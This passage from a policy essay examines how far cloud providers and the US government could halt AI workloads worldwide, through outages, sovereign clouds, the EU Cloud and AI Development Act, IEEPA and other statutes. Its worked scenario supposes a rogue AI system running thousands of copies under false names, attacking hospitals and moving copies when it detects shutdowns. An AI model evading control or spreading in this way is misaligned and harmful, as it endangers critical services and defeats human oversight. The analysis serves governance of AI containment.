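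Amazon also runs some global functions from Virginia by design. According to AWS re:Post, these include account management, the service for grouping a company's accounts, and the creation and deletion of storage containers. Machines in Frankfurt can run without Virginia, but some decisions about the accounts that own them depend on computers in the United States. Separately run sovereign clouds are meant to remove this dependence.

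After its own outage, Amazon disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide. Like Google's red button, this shows that headquarters can switch off one of its own programs in every region, though Amazon didn't say how long disabling it took.

### Microsoft's overloaded gateways

On November 12, 2026, many customers lost access to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office services, for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic to its email service. A July update introduced the defect, which caused no problems for more than three months. Then maintenance reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the Teams messaging service moved to the same gateways, and North American use reached its daily peak.

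When overloaded servers stopped responding, Microsoft's software sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Microsoft separates its infrastructure into regional units, but another fault kept the separation from containing the failure, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

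Microsoft's outage is weaker evidence of central control than Google's, because nobody sent a command that reached every region at once. It also affected office services, not the rented machines on which customers run AI systems. It is better evidence of how hard it can be to restart a service. Waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again each time they came back, and Microsoft's usual tools couldn't quickly undo a change from July, so engineers had to write a new update. If a government ordered a large service to pause for an hour, the service might stay down for much longer.

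### Refusing new jobs and revoking credentials

A provider's main ways to stop a workload are to refuse new jobs, revoke credentials, terminate machines or cut their power. Refusing new jobs is the easiest to do from headquarters, and Google did it by accident in every region within minutes in June 2025. But if an AI system is already running on rented machines, refusing new jobs only prevents it from adding more or replacing any that break.

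Refusal is much more effective against a model that the provider hosts itself, because every question to the model is a new request. On February 27, 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter shared by all its Gemini models, and its cloud customers got errors from every Gemini model for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). The errors affected only US regions and the global endpoint, an address that isn't tied to one region. Amazon's withdrawal of Fable 5 is stronger evidence, because it was deliberate and covered all regions.

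Credentials are the digital keys that people and programs use to prove they may access a service. AWS's identity system must authorize every operation in its cloud, so revoking a customer's credentials should lock the customer out of the controls and cut its programs off from other Amazon services. Headquarters can do this remotely because the provider's own engineers maintain the identity system's software. An accident at Microsoft had a similar effect on a small scale. According to The Stack's *Microsoft 365 outage*, an automated key replacement prevented the management system of Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US public bodies, from reading the rules on who had access.

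Losing credentials can disable a running workload. During Amazon's outage, the credentials of some Redshift machines expired before the software could renew them. Amazon's automation tried to replace the machines but couldn't launch new ones, so customers couldn't run queries. The last of these customers got their service back almost 14 hours after the main outage ended. However, a program that needs nothing from outside its own machine could keep running after its credentials expired.

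A failure in an identity system doesn't revoke permissions by itself. AWS's *Appendix A* explains that Amazon designed its system to keep recognizing existing permissions if the control plane fails, and that changes to permissions go through the control plane. To lock a customer out, the provider therefore has to change the customer's permissions and wait for the change to reach the regions.

### Terminating machines and cutting power

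Terminating a rented machine is an ordinary control-plane action. Customers do it every day over the internet, often from another country, so an engineer in Seattle with the right permissions could do it to a machine in Frankfurt. There is less public evidence that a provider could terminate machines in every region at once. The nearest example in these outages came in October 2025, when faulty health checks led Amazon's software to terminate some of its own machines in one region. Those machines ran Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers.

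The hyperscalers could probably still terminate machines worldwide, because they have the necessary commands in every region, but they might have to override protections first. After its outage, for example, Amazon said it would limit how much capacity a network load balancer, which distributes traffic among machines, could remove when health checks fail. Engineers add such limits because mass removals are usually mistakes.

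Terminating machines also works poorly unless the provider refuses new jobs at the same time, because many customers use software that automatically replaces machines that disappear. When part of Google's London region failed in October 2026, such software started replacements in neighboring data centers, as far as there was room. A hospital wants this in an emergency, but it means that a halt in one place can just move the workload to another.

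The London failure is also the best recent example of what happens when a data center loses power. At 6:53 am on October 20, a fault in an underground cable cut off the electricity. A second line was disconnected for repairs, but a control unit detected voltage on it and so didn't start the generators. The batteries lasted a few minutes, and by 7:00 am the servers were off. Staff tried to switch supplies through the control unit, which blocked them, and power was not restored from a standby line until 7:54 am. Google then had to check storage devices that had stopped without warning, and it took until 1:08 pm to get almost all customers' machines working again.

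A power cut stops a program, whatever credentials it has. But data centers have spare supply lines, batteries and generators to keep the power on, and nobody at Google's headquarters caused the London failure or could fix it without people at the site. In June 2026, a fire at another company's building in Delhi forced an emergency power shutdown of Google's networking equipment there. In an earlier accident in Microsoft's West US 2 region, an emergency power-off system activated unexpectedly and cut power to some racks, according to The Stack.

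None of these cases shows a provider cutting power from another country. Some sites may allow it, but a provider ordered to cut power would probably need help from local staff, and sometimes from a separate company that owns the building. The host state can give orders to both.

A provider can also disconnect machines from the network. Microsoft did this by accident in July 2026, when it removed routes from network equipment in its West US region and disrupted services for five hours, according to *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026). Disconnection could stop an AI system from attacking other computers, but its programs might keep running and resume the attack when the connection returned.

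### Finding one workload among thousands of customers

A provider can stop everything in a region without knowing what any machine is doing. But a region that runs a harmful AI system may also run hospital records, card payments and the tax office's website, so a government would normally want only the AI system stopped, and someone would first have to find it.

How much a provider can see depends on what it sells. If it hosts a model, as Amazon did with Fable 5, it knows the model by name and can remove it from the list. If a customer rents machines and installs its own software, the provider knows who pays, which chips the machines have, where they are, how long they run and roughly how much data they send, but it doesn't normally know what the software is for. Customers expect this privacy, and many of them are banks, governments or competitors of the provider.

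A provider might be able to spot a very large training run from billing records alone, because few customers use thousands of AI chips together for weeks. Copies of a finished model are harder to recognize. A customer service chatbot, a coding assistant and a system that breaks into other people's computers can use the same chips for similar lengths of time. They differ in their prompts and answers, which the provider normally doesn't read.

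Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 accounts use AI chips, and 50 of them run the harmful system. If a test catches all 50 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags about 1,000 innocent accounts. Stopping every flagged account would halt about 20 innocent customers for each guilty one. Checking the accounts first would reduce the damage but give the system longer to operate.

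The provider could try to look inside its customers' machines. It runs the software that divides each physical server among customers, which can give it access to the machines' memory unless the customers use confidential computing. But searching every customer's machines would be drastic, and the government would need a legal basis other than the CLOUD Act. Analysts would also have to recognize the harmful system in what they found, and someone might have modified it.

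Resellers make the search even harder. Confluent rents machines from Google and uses them to serve its own customers, who may have no account with Google. If one of a reseller's customers ran the harmful system, Google might know only the reseller's name. It could ask the reseller to find the customer, which would involve another company and perhaps another country's law. Or it could close the reseller's whole account, which would cut off everyone else who depended on it.

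A government that needed to act quickly might instead order the provider to stop every rented machine with AI chips. The provider could identify these machines immediately, because it has to know which servers contain which chips to rent them out. The order would miss any copies running on ordinary processors and would also stop medical image analysis, fraud detection and much scientific research. People who rely on this work would have a strong claim to the host state's help, even if that state also wanted the harmful system stopped.

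## Clouds built to survive a cutoff and the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

Cloud companies have started selling services designed to keep running if the US government orders an American parent company to stop them. They market these as "sovereign clouds," but the designs differ greatly. In some, an American company owns the data centers and employs everyone who could carry out the order. In others, a European or Chinese company runs the machines using American software.

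### Who could carry out an order from the parent

Three questions help to compare these designs: who employs the operators, who holds the encryption keys, and how long the cloud would last if its American supplier stopped sending updates. The last column of the table is partly guesswork because none of these clouds has been through a real cutoff.

| Design | Operators work for | Encryption keys | Without American updates |
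|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's European subsidiaries | Amazon or the customer | Perhaps a long time, using a copy of the source code |
| Microsoft's ordinary European regions | Microsoft | Microsoft or the customer | Depends on partners taking over |
| Partner-run clouds (S3NS, Bleu, Delos) | A European company | The partner or the customer | Probably months |
| Air-gapped systems | The customer or its contractor | The customer | As long as the customer accepts aging software |
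| Amazon and Microsoft regions in China | A Chinese company | The operator or the customer | Probably months |

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It has its own control plane, identity system and billing, so a command from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle shouldn't reach it. Staff who live in the EU run it, and Amazon has promised them access to a copy of the source code in an emergency. A court-appointed administrator would have a much better chance of keeping this cloud running than of doing the same for an ordinary Amazon region.

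But Amazon still owns it through a German limited company (a GmbH), and the shareholders of a GmbH can give its managers binding instructions. The managers may refuse an unlawful instruction, but the EU blocking statute doesn't currently list the laws the US government would probably use. They would need another legal ground to refuse, such as a German order to keep the service running. Amazon's engineers in the United States also write most of the updates, which the European staff would have to check for anything that could stop the machines.

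Microsoft relied more on promises. In April 2025, its president, Brad Smith, said the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe (Ortiz Freuler, 2025, *'Kill Switch Shield' and the Recurring Erosion of Trust in US Tech*). Microsoft also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if a court made it suspend its services.

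Microsoft fought a long court case over the Dublin emails, but the emails stayed in Dublin while the courts decided. If an order to stop machines took effect immediately, Microsoft would have to comply while it sued, unless a judge paused the order. The promise also concerns Microsoft's operations in Europe as a whole, so it may not cover an order to drop one customer or stop one AI system.

The Swiss copy would help only if the partners had engineers who could maintain the code and enough machines to run it. They would also need the customers' data, much of which would be in data centers that Microsoft owns. Ortiz Freuler compares Microsoft's promises to Privacy Shield, an EU-US data agreement that the EU's top court struck down in 2020. He argues that both change how people govern a system without changing its code or its owner, so they work only if those in control respect them.

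In a partner-run cloud, a European company operates the American supplier's software. In France, S3NS runs Google's software and is majority-owned by the defense and electronics company Thales, while Google holds a minority stake. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's software in France, and SAP's subsidiary Delos does the same for public bodies in Germany. A US order to Google or Microsoft doesn't bind these companies. The American supplier could stop sending software, but it shouldn't be able to log in and shut down the machines, as long as the partner inspects each update before installing it.

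The partner would then be like John Brown Engineering in 1982, which could build turbines only until it ran out of American rotors. On the first day, customers would probably notice nothing, because the control plane is in the partner's own data centers. Over the next weeks, people would discover security flaws that the partner couldn't easily fix without the source code. Later, certificates might expire, and new servers might need software that the partner didn't have. The US government could also threaten the partners directly, because Thales and SAP do a lot of business in the United States, as Telekom Deutschland's group did when it cut off Bank Melli.

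An air-gapped cloud has no connection to the internet or to its supplier. Google sells one, and the German armed forces' IT company, BWI, ordered it in 2025. The customer decides when to bring in updates, and nobody at Google's California headquarters can send the machines a command. The arrangement has drawbacks that armies will accept more readily than hospitals. The customer has to find its own operators, buy enough capacity in advance, and do without AI models that run only on the developer's or cloud provider's machines.

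The China regions are the oldest example of hyperscalers handing over operations to local companies. Sinnet runs Amazon's Beijing region, NWCD runs its Ningxia region, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Chinese cloud. Customers need separate accounts that don't work in Amazon's or Microsoft's other regions. If the US government ordered Amazon to stop a workload in Beijing, Amazon would have to ask Sinnet, and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might forbid Sinnet to help. These arrangements show that hyperscalers will sell their technology through a local operator if a government insists and the market is large enough. However, Chinese operators have to obey the Chinese government, so their customers are less exposed to US orders but more exposed to Chinese ones.

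### Four levels of assurance

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* points out that the suspension of Anthropic's models nine days later demonstrated the dependence European policymakers had been warning about.

The memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) warns that foreign laws can force foreign providers to hand over data, and that "unilateral decisions" by foreign actors can disrupt their services. The draft's recitals, which explain its purpose, also list embargoes and sanctions as possible tools of coercion. The memorandum discusses data access and disruption together, much as Virkkunen did at the press conference, but the detailed criteria treat them separately, so a provider could pass the data access test and fail the disruption test.

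The draft sorts cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", and a service must meet the criteria for all lower levels to qualify for a higher one. The table lists the criteria and the Commission's estimates of how public contracts would divide among the levels, as reported in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026).

| Level | Can an American-owned provider qualify? | Who checks | Share of public contracts |
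|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, through an EU company with its infrastructure and data in the EU | The provider, then a national authority | About 70% |
| 2 | Yes, if it proves that its parent and home government can't read data or disrupt the service | An independent auditor, then a national authority | About 20% |
| 3 | Only if the Commission approves its home country | Same as level 2 | Under 10% |
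| 4 | No | Same as level 2 | About 1% |

Level 1 is mostly about location, but a foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country has no law requiring it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Propp thinks this requirement may conflict with US law. If it does, American companies could fail even the lowest level.

Level 2 matters most for American providers. It requires staff to be in the EU and all technical support to come from there. The provider must also prevent its foreign parent from making it apply foreign sanctions, unless they are legitimate under EU or national law. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), auditors should ask a foreign-controlled provider for evidence that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request to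 access data or disrupt the service.

A promise to go to court, like Microsoft's, wouldn't meet that standard, because the company could still comply if it lost. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud comes closer, since its American staff shouldn't have access. But an auditor would still have to decide whether managers who take instructions from an American shareholder are legally unable to obey one. The draft lets each provider choose and pay its auditor, subject to rules on independence. The national authority and its counterparts in other member states then review the evidence, and the Commission settles disputes they can't resolve.

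This part of the proposal is in some tension with its own reasoning. The European Commission writes that providers' special versions of their services "do not address the core sovereignty issues". Yet at level 2, it would accept a service under foreign control if the safeguards were good enough. Perhaps it expects few American services to pass. But if auditors are lenient, level 2 could certify the products that the Commission considers inadequate.

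Level 3 requires staff to be EU citizens and excludes foreign control unless the Commission approves the controlling country. That country must have an EU decision accepting its data protection rules, keep its own market open to European cloud providers, and have no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt service or enforce sanctions that Europe doesn't accept. The United States has a data protection decision for commercial transfers, but Propp thinks the condition on disruption could still rule it out. The draft also requires that the country have no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. After June 2026, it is hard to see how the United States could meet that condition.

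Level 4 extends the test to the service's software. No foreign country or company may have effective control over how it is designed, maintained and developed. This would seem to rule out S3NS, Bleu and Delos, since Google and Microsoft decide what goes into the software those services run.

The same three clouds might reach level 3. Auditors would check shareholdings and any other link that gives a foreign company similar control, including very long supply agreements combined with structural ties. A cloud that depends on one American company for almost all its software might fail on that ground. But according to a note in the European Commission's annexes, joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify, apparently at level 3.

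### Which customers must use which level

The draft would bind public bodies when they buy cloud services. Within a year of its entry into force, each member state would have to identify which public activities help preserve public order, in areas such as energy, health, defense, policing and justice, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity. All other public bodies would need at least level 1. For example, a town's library catalog might be at level 1 and a justice ministry's case files at level 3. The Commission could overrule a choice it found inadequate.

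A public body could buy a service outside these rules if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had drawn no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. The first exception could be broad. In 2023, according to Propp, France's data protection authority and courts concluded that only Microsoft could host the country's Health Data Hub, which holds French residents' health records. France has since decided to move it to a French provider, so a finding that no alternative exists may not stay true for long.

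Private companies could still buy any cloud service they liked. Those in highly critical sectors, such as banks and power companies, could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later require assessments and safeguards in specific circumstances. The draft would therefore do little at first for a private hospital or a carmaker that fears an American cutoff.

### France's SecNumCloud

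The proposal builds on ideas that European countries have already tried, notably France's SecNumCloud certification, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, sets the certification's rules. The 2022 version requires providers to have their headquarters in the EU and to be able to run the service independently of their foreign suppliers. It also limits non-EU shareholders to 24% each and 39% in total.

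SecNumCloud allows American software. S3NS obtained the certification in December 2025 while running Google's technology. SecNumCloud is therefore closer to level 3 of the EU proposal than to level 4, although SecNumCloud and the proposal define control differently. SecNumCloud's ownership percentages are easier to check, but a supplier with no shares can still have a great deal of power over a company that can't work without its software. The EU's broader test could catch such a supplier, but it would make auditors' decisions harder to predict.

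### Exclusion, cost and the remaining American parts

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, accuses the EU of shutting out American companies because of their nationality. Heiber (2026), in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, notes that the United States trusts European companies with very sensitive work. Leonardo DRS makes parts for the Navy's ballistic missile submarines, Airbus provides the basic design for 42 military communications satellites, and Thales supplies passport covers and the cryptographic systems used in border checks. The Chamber wants Europe to show American cloud companies the same trust. Propp adds that foreign companies can qualify for the highest level of FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services.

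These examples show real openness, but a cloud provider has to keep its service running every day, whereas a submarine part keeps working even if its maker's government has a dispute with Washington. The United States also requires foreign-owned companies with classified contracts to insulate that work from their owners. Leonardo DRS, whose majority owner is Italian, operates under such arrangements. Level 2 applies a similar idea to American cloud companies. The Chamber's complaint is stronger against level 4, which no American-owned provider could reach however well it insulated itself.

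Opponents also cite an industry-commissioned estimate of €115 billion in costs. Any such total depends heavily on how many customers would have to move and how far. By the European Commission's figures, about 70% of public contracts need only level 1, which American companies' European subsidiaries largely meet already, unless they fail the condition on software flaws. The Commission accepts that public authorities and companies would face direct compliance costs, but expects cheaper IT systems, faster purchasing and more predictable rules to offset them. That may be true over many years, but a ministry that has to rebuild its systems on a new cloud within 12 months would pay most of the cost at the start.

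Some Europeans criticize the draft for doing too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future argue that the draft is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative, because it treats dependence as a question of information security. The Commission's estimates give this some support. It estimates that Levels 3 and 4 together cover at most about 11% of contracts. According to Propp, the French provider OVHcloud has estimated that European companies need 15% of public purchasing closed to foreign competition to reach a competitive size. The contracts at Levels 3 and 4 could be larger than average, however, which would make their share of spending higher than their share of contracts.

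*Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, by CISPE, a trade body for European cloud companies, identifies a loophole that would let a European reseller meet the criteria itself while selling a service that depends on a foreign-controlled supplier. At levels 3 and 4, the draft act counts a company as a subcontractor only if it may need access to classified or sensitive information. But a supplier that never sees a customer's files may still be able to stop the customer's programs, so the definition is a poor fit for a law meant to prevent disruption as well as disclosure.

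Chavez raises the more basic problem that a European-owned cloud still depends on American chips, software and AI models. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, makes a similar argument and would replace the ownership tests with technical safeguards such as customer-held encryption keys and protection of data during processing. Like the Lyon company's keys, these safeguards would help against disclosure orders but not against a cutoff.

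The draft leaves out two of Chavez's three dependencies. Its criteria exclude hardware. They cover the service through which customers reach an AI system, but not the system itself or its underlying model. A defense ministry could therefore use a level 4 cloud to reach Fable 5 and still lose the model within hours of an order like the one in June 2026.

These dependencies would fail at different speeds, though. A model that runs on its developer's machines can disappear within hours of a cutoff. Software remains usable until missing updates make it dangerous, and chips keep working for years after their maker stops selling them. Changing who owns and operates the cloud could give a customer months instead of hours to find a replacement, but Europe would still depend on American technology. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines would add further protection, if the model were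 good enough for the work.

European ownership doesn't fully protect a provider from foreign orders either. OVHcloud has publicly acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act, and Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data in a criminal case, as Propp notes. A European company with a large American business could fail to meet the EU's criteria for the same reason an American company would.

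### Where the bill stands

The draft needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, according to the European Parliament's procedure summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. In November, members of the Parliament called for the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on November 18, still lists the proposal as legislation in progress. It reports that several EU organizations support the proposal and that most of those who consider it discriminatory are from outside the EU.

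Both institutions can still change the levels, and the US government is lobbying against sovereignty rules of this kind. Even after the law enters into force, governments would have a year to assess their activities and up to another year to move those that need a different cloud. A public body worried about an American cutoff in 2027 will have to make its own arrangements.

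## A worldwide halt order, worked through step by step

No government has publicly ordered a cloud company to stop running workloads in every country at once. The closest precedents are orders to cancel sales, hand over data or drop customers.

| Case | Who gave the order | What it demanded | How fast it worked | What the host state did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruehauf, 1965 | US Treasury | Cancel a sale of trailers for China | It failed | A French court appointed an administrator after about a month | The Treasury dropped the matter |
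| Soviet pipeline, 1982 | President Reagan | Stop supplying pipeline equipment | Dresser France stopped work for about two months | France requisitioned the work, and Britain forbade compliance | Reagan withdrew the controls after five months |
| Microsoft Ireland, 2013–2018 | A US judge | Hand over one customer's emails | Not during four years in court | Ireland filed briefs | Congress changed the law |
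| Bank Melli, 2018 | Nobody directly (US sanctions) | Stop dealing with the bank | 11 days | A German court told Telekom to keep the lines running | The court found that Telekom broke the EU ban |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Nobody directly (US and British sanctions) | Stop dealing with the bank | About a week at Microsoft | A Dutch court ordered access to the bank's records | The bank went bankrupt |
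| ICC, from 2025 | Nobody directly (US sanctions) | Stop serving listed staff, later the whole court | About three months for the prosecutor's email | The Netherlands condemned the sanctions | Unresolved, with a license for IT services |
| Nayara, 2025 | Nobody directly (EU sanctions) | Stop supplying the refiner | Days | India refused to recognize the sanctions | Microsoft restored service within days |
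| Nexperia, from 2025 | Dutch minister | Keep assets and know-how in place | A week at headquarters, never in the Chinese factories | China banned exports from those factories | Unresolved, with the company split in two |
| Anthropic, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Keep foreigners from using two AI models | About four hours | Nothing, for lack of time | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |

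Companies complied fastest when they could do so with their own software, and host states did best when the disputed goods were already finished and on their territory. But in all the fast cases, the company knew which customer or product it had to remove, and there was only one.

Suppose an AI system is breaking into hospitals and power companies, and several thousand copies of it are running on machines rented under false names. US investigators have found sixty of the accounts and believe there are many more. At noon in Washington, the president orders Amazon, Microsoft and Google to stop all AI workloads in every region until investigators can identify the accounts running the system. In practice, the order covers every rented machine with AI chips and every AI model that the three companies host.

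The order is so broad because providers can see only part of what their customers do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as governments use banks to fight money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, record who uses how much computing power, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by restricting access. One of the paper's examples of enforcement is disabling an uncontrollable AI system that behaves like a computer worm, which is close to this scenario.

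Heim and colleagues considered it highly feasible for a provider to cut off an account. They thought providers could probably also use billing and hardware data to tell large-scale training from large-scale use of a finished model. But in 2024 a provider couldn't cut off one particular model across all its customers without looking at their code or data, although Heim and colleagues thought further technical work might make this possible. The proposals also focus on the few customers who rent enormous amounts of computing power, while copies of a finished system can run unnoticed in much smaller accounts, so the provider doesn't know which accounts to cut off.

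### Step one: legal power

Heim and colleagues left the international legal questions to later research. Richardson and colleagues have since estimated how many foreign data centers American companies run. A president would still need a statute that authorizes the order.

The most likely choice is IEEPA, the main statute behind American sanctions. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* requires the president to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then prohibit or compel the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. He may also block its use "during the pendency of an investigation", which suits a temporary halt while investigators look for copies. He should consult Congress first if possible and must report to it immediately, but he doesn't have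 to wait for a vote or a judge.

The threat is clearly foreign if foreign hackers released the AI system, but less clearly so if an American company built the system and lost control of it in Virginia. In that case, the government would argue that the copies abroad now make the threat substantially foreign. Judges have rarely second-guessed a president's declaration of an emergency.

Amazon's machines in Frankfurt are held by a German subsidiary, which is legally a foreign company, so IEEPA's property condition would probably cover all of them, including any that a company in Ohio rents. It probably wouldn't cover a machine in Ohio rented by the same company, unless a foreigner had an interest in it. The government could argue that Amazon's foreign shareholders have such an interest, but a court that accepted this argument would turn a law about foreign threats into a general power over American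 business. Under IEEPA alone, copies in American customers' accounts at American data centers could keep running.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA doesn't authorize the president to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in a long list of powers. The majority answered that a tariff is a tax, and that when Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it says so clearly.

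A halt order is much closer to the powers on the list. The majority described those powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", for instance by prohibiting transactions. An order forbidding Amazon to rent out machines in Frankfurt fits that description.

The ruling would still give opponents of a halt an argument. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for highly consequential powers. They refused to make an exception for emergencies and treated the lack of precedent as a warning sign. A worldwide halt would be highly consequential and has no precedent. But those three justices were not a majority, and they put particular weight on Congress's control of taxation. My forecast is uncertain, but courts would probably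 uphold a short halt of machines abroad and grow less patient as the weeks passed.

IEEPA's exemptions for informational materials and personal communications could also provide grounds for challenging the order. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, largely because of these exemptions. The government would have a better case here if it stopped the machines because they were being used for break-ins, regardless of what the programs on them wrote, but most of the machines it stopped would not be used that way.

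The statute also protects anyone who acts in good faith under an IEEPA order from liability "in any court." That provision would protect Amazon from its customers' lawsuits in the United States, but a judge in Frankfurt wouldn't have to apply it.

Export controls are quicker to use but fit the scenario less well. Commerce could send an "is informed" letter that afternoon, but an American using a machine in Ohio isn't exporting anything, and Commerce has not treated cloud rental as an export. Rudolph (2025), in *A ‘Kill Switch’ Could Shutter Europe’s Access to US Tech. Here’s How*, suggests that a president could put European customers on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive American technology. That could cut off a known customer, but the customers in this scenario are using false names. Rudolph, a former White House cybersecurity official, also mentions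 the less formal method of threatening the providers' federal contracts.

The Defense Production Act could fill the gap for American customers, because it requires neither a foreign threat nor foreign property. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined the act after the Pentagon threatened to use it to get Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms. The act lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The government regularly uses the priority power but has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as copper and aluminum.

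None of these powers lets the government order work to stop. The government might get the same result by claiming all the AI machines and leaving them idle, or by allocating none of them to commercial customers. Its lawyers could argue that it was asking for a service the companies already sell, which would avoid one difficulty Rozenshtein saw in forcing Anthropic to retrain its model. Judges might reply that Congress passed the act to get things produced, and the major questions doctrine could count against the government again. The act also doesn't clearly apply to machines abroad. Congress had last extended it to September 2026, but the administration was still announcing new uses in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

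Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks closer to a shutdown power. Under the U.S. Code, a president who proclaims a state or threat of war may close "any facility or station for wire communication". The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary of a bill to limit this power, warns that the power could be used to order internet providers to stop operating indefinitely. Such an order would cover American customers too.

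But an AI system attacking hospitals doesn't amount to a threat of war unless a foreign state is behind it. A related power over radio stations applies in any national emergency, but it wouldn't cover servers. A data center probably doesn't count as a facility for wire communication either, although its network connections might. Nothing in the section suggests Congress meant it to apply in Frankfurt. The penalties are also dated. A company that willfully disobeys can ordinarily be fined no more than $5,000.

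Several bills before Congress in 2026 come closer to addressing the problem. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu introduced it in July, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack. If the developer still controls the model, this could work as quickly as the Anthropic order did. If strangers are running copies under false names, the developer may be unable to shut those copies down, and the law would have to cover cloud providers too.

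The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill from July, would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and report safety incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). These requirements could give the government earlier warning. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for adding language to the bill on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

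Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model's release or use if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The AI system in this scenario could pose a risk from two of those three sources.

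The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft, though the language it called imprecise concerned which state laws the bill would override. The court requirement makes sense for a dispute over a planned release, but it would delay the halt if the system was already spreading.

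Under existing law, the president would therefore probably use IEEPA for foreign customers and machines abroad, and the Defense Production Act for American customers at home. The broad order would have a stronger legal basis for machines in Frankfurt than for those in Ohio. For the sixty known accounts, ordinary warrants and injunctions against hacking should be enough, as they have been against networks of hijacked computers.

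Its weaknesses might not matter on the first day. Rozenshtein expected that a company facing a Defense Production Act order would comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, which can happen within days. The three providers would probably do the same, because few executives would want to defend leaving the machines on if the government turned out to be right about the hospitals.

### Step two: the first day

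All three companies would need to start at the same moment. If they worked region by region, as they usually do with risky changes, the AI system would have time to detect that copies in Virginia were disappearing and move the others.

The cloud providers would first refuse to start any new AI machines and withdraw the models they host. Then they would send stop commands to the machines already running, overriding any built-in limits on mass shutdowns. Staff would have to work through any machines that didn't respond, and in a few places someone might have to cut the power by hand.

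A careful order would tell providers to "stop" rented machines rather than "terminate" them. Stopping a machine usually leaves the customer's main disks intact, while terminating it can delete them. With the disks intact, innocent customers could resume their work and investigators could examine the data. Customers would still lose anything held only in a machine's memory or temporary storage, and anyone training a model would lose the work done since the last save.

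No provider has publicly tested such a shutdown, so its speed is uncertain. Google turned off a faulty check in every region within 40 minutes in 2025, and Amazon withdrew Fable 5 about four hours after Anthropic got its letter. Stopping rented machines would be harder than either. Most of the machines could plausibly be off by midnight in Washington, 12 hours after the order, though some could keep running for a day or more. The companies would take longer if the government asked them to spare hospitals or emergency services, because someone would have to list them.

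Courts and ministries abroad need more time than that, since they took between a week and two months to act in the earlier cases. In most cases, the machines would already be off when a foreign court ruled, and the court would be deciding whether they should be turned back on.

European customers may expect a longer warning. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* cites recent statements that cloud services would keep running for at least six months after someone triggered a kill switch. That might be true if an American company stopped sending updates, but not if it sent a stop command.

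### Step three: where host states would resist

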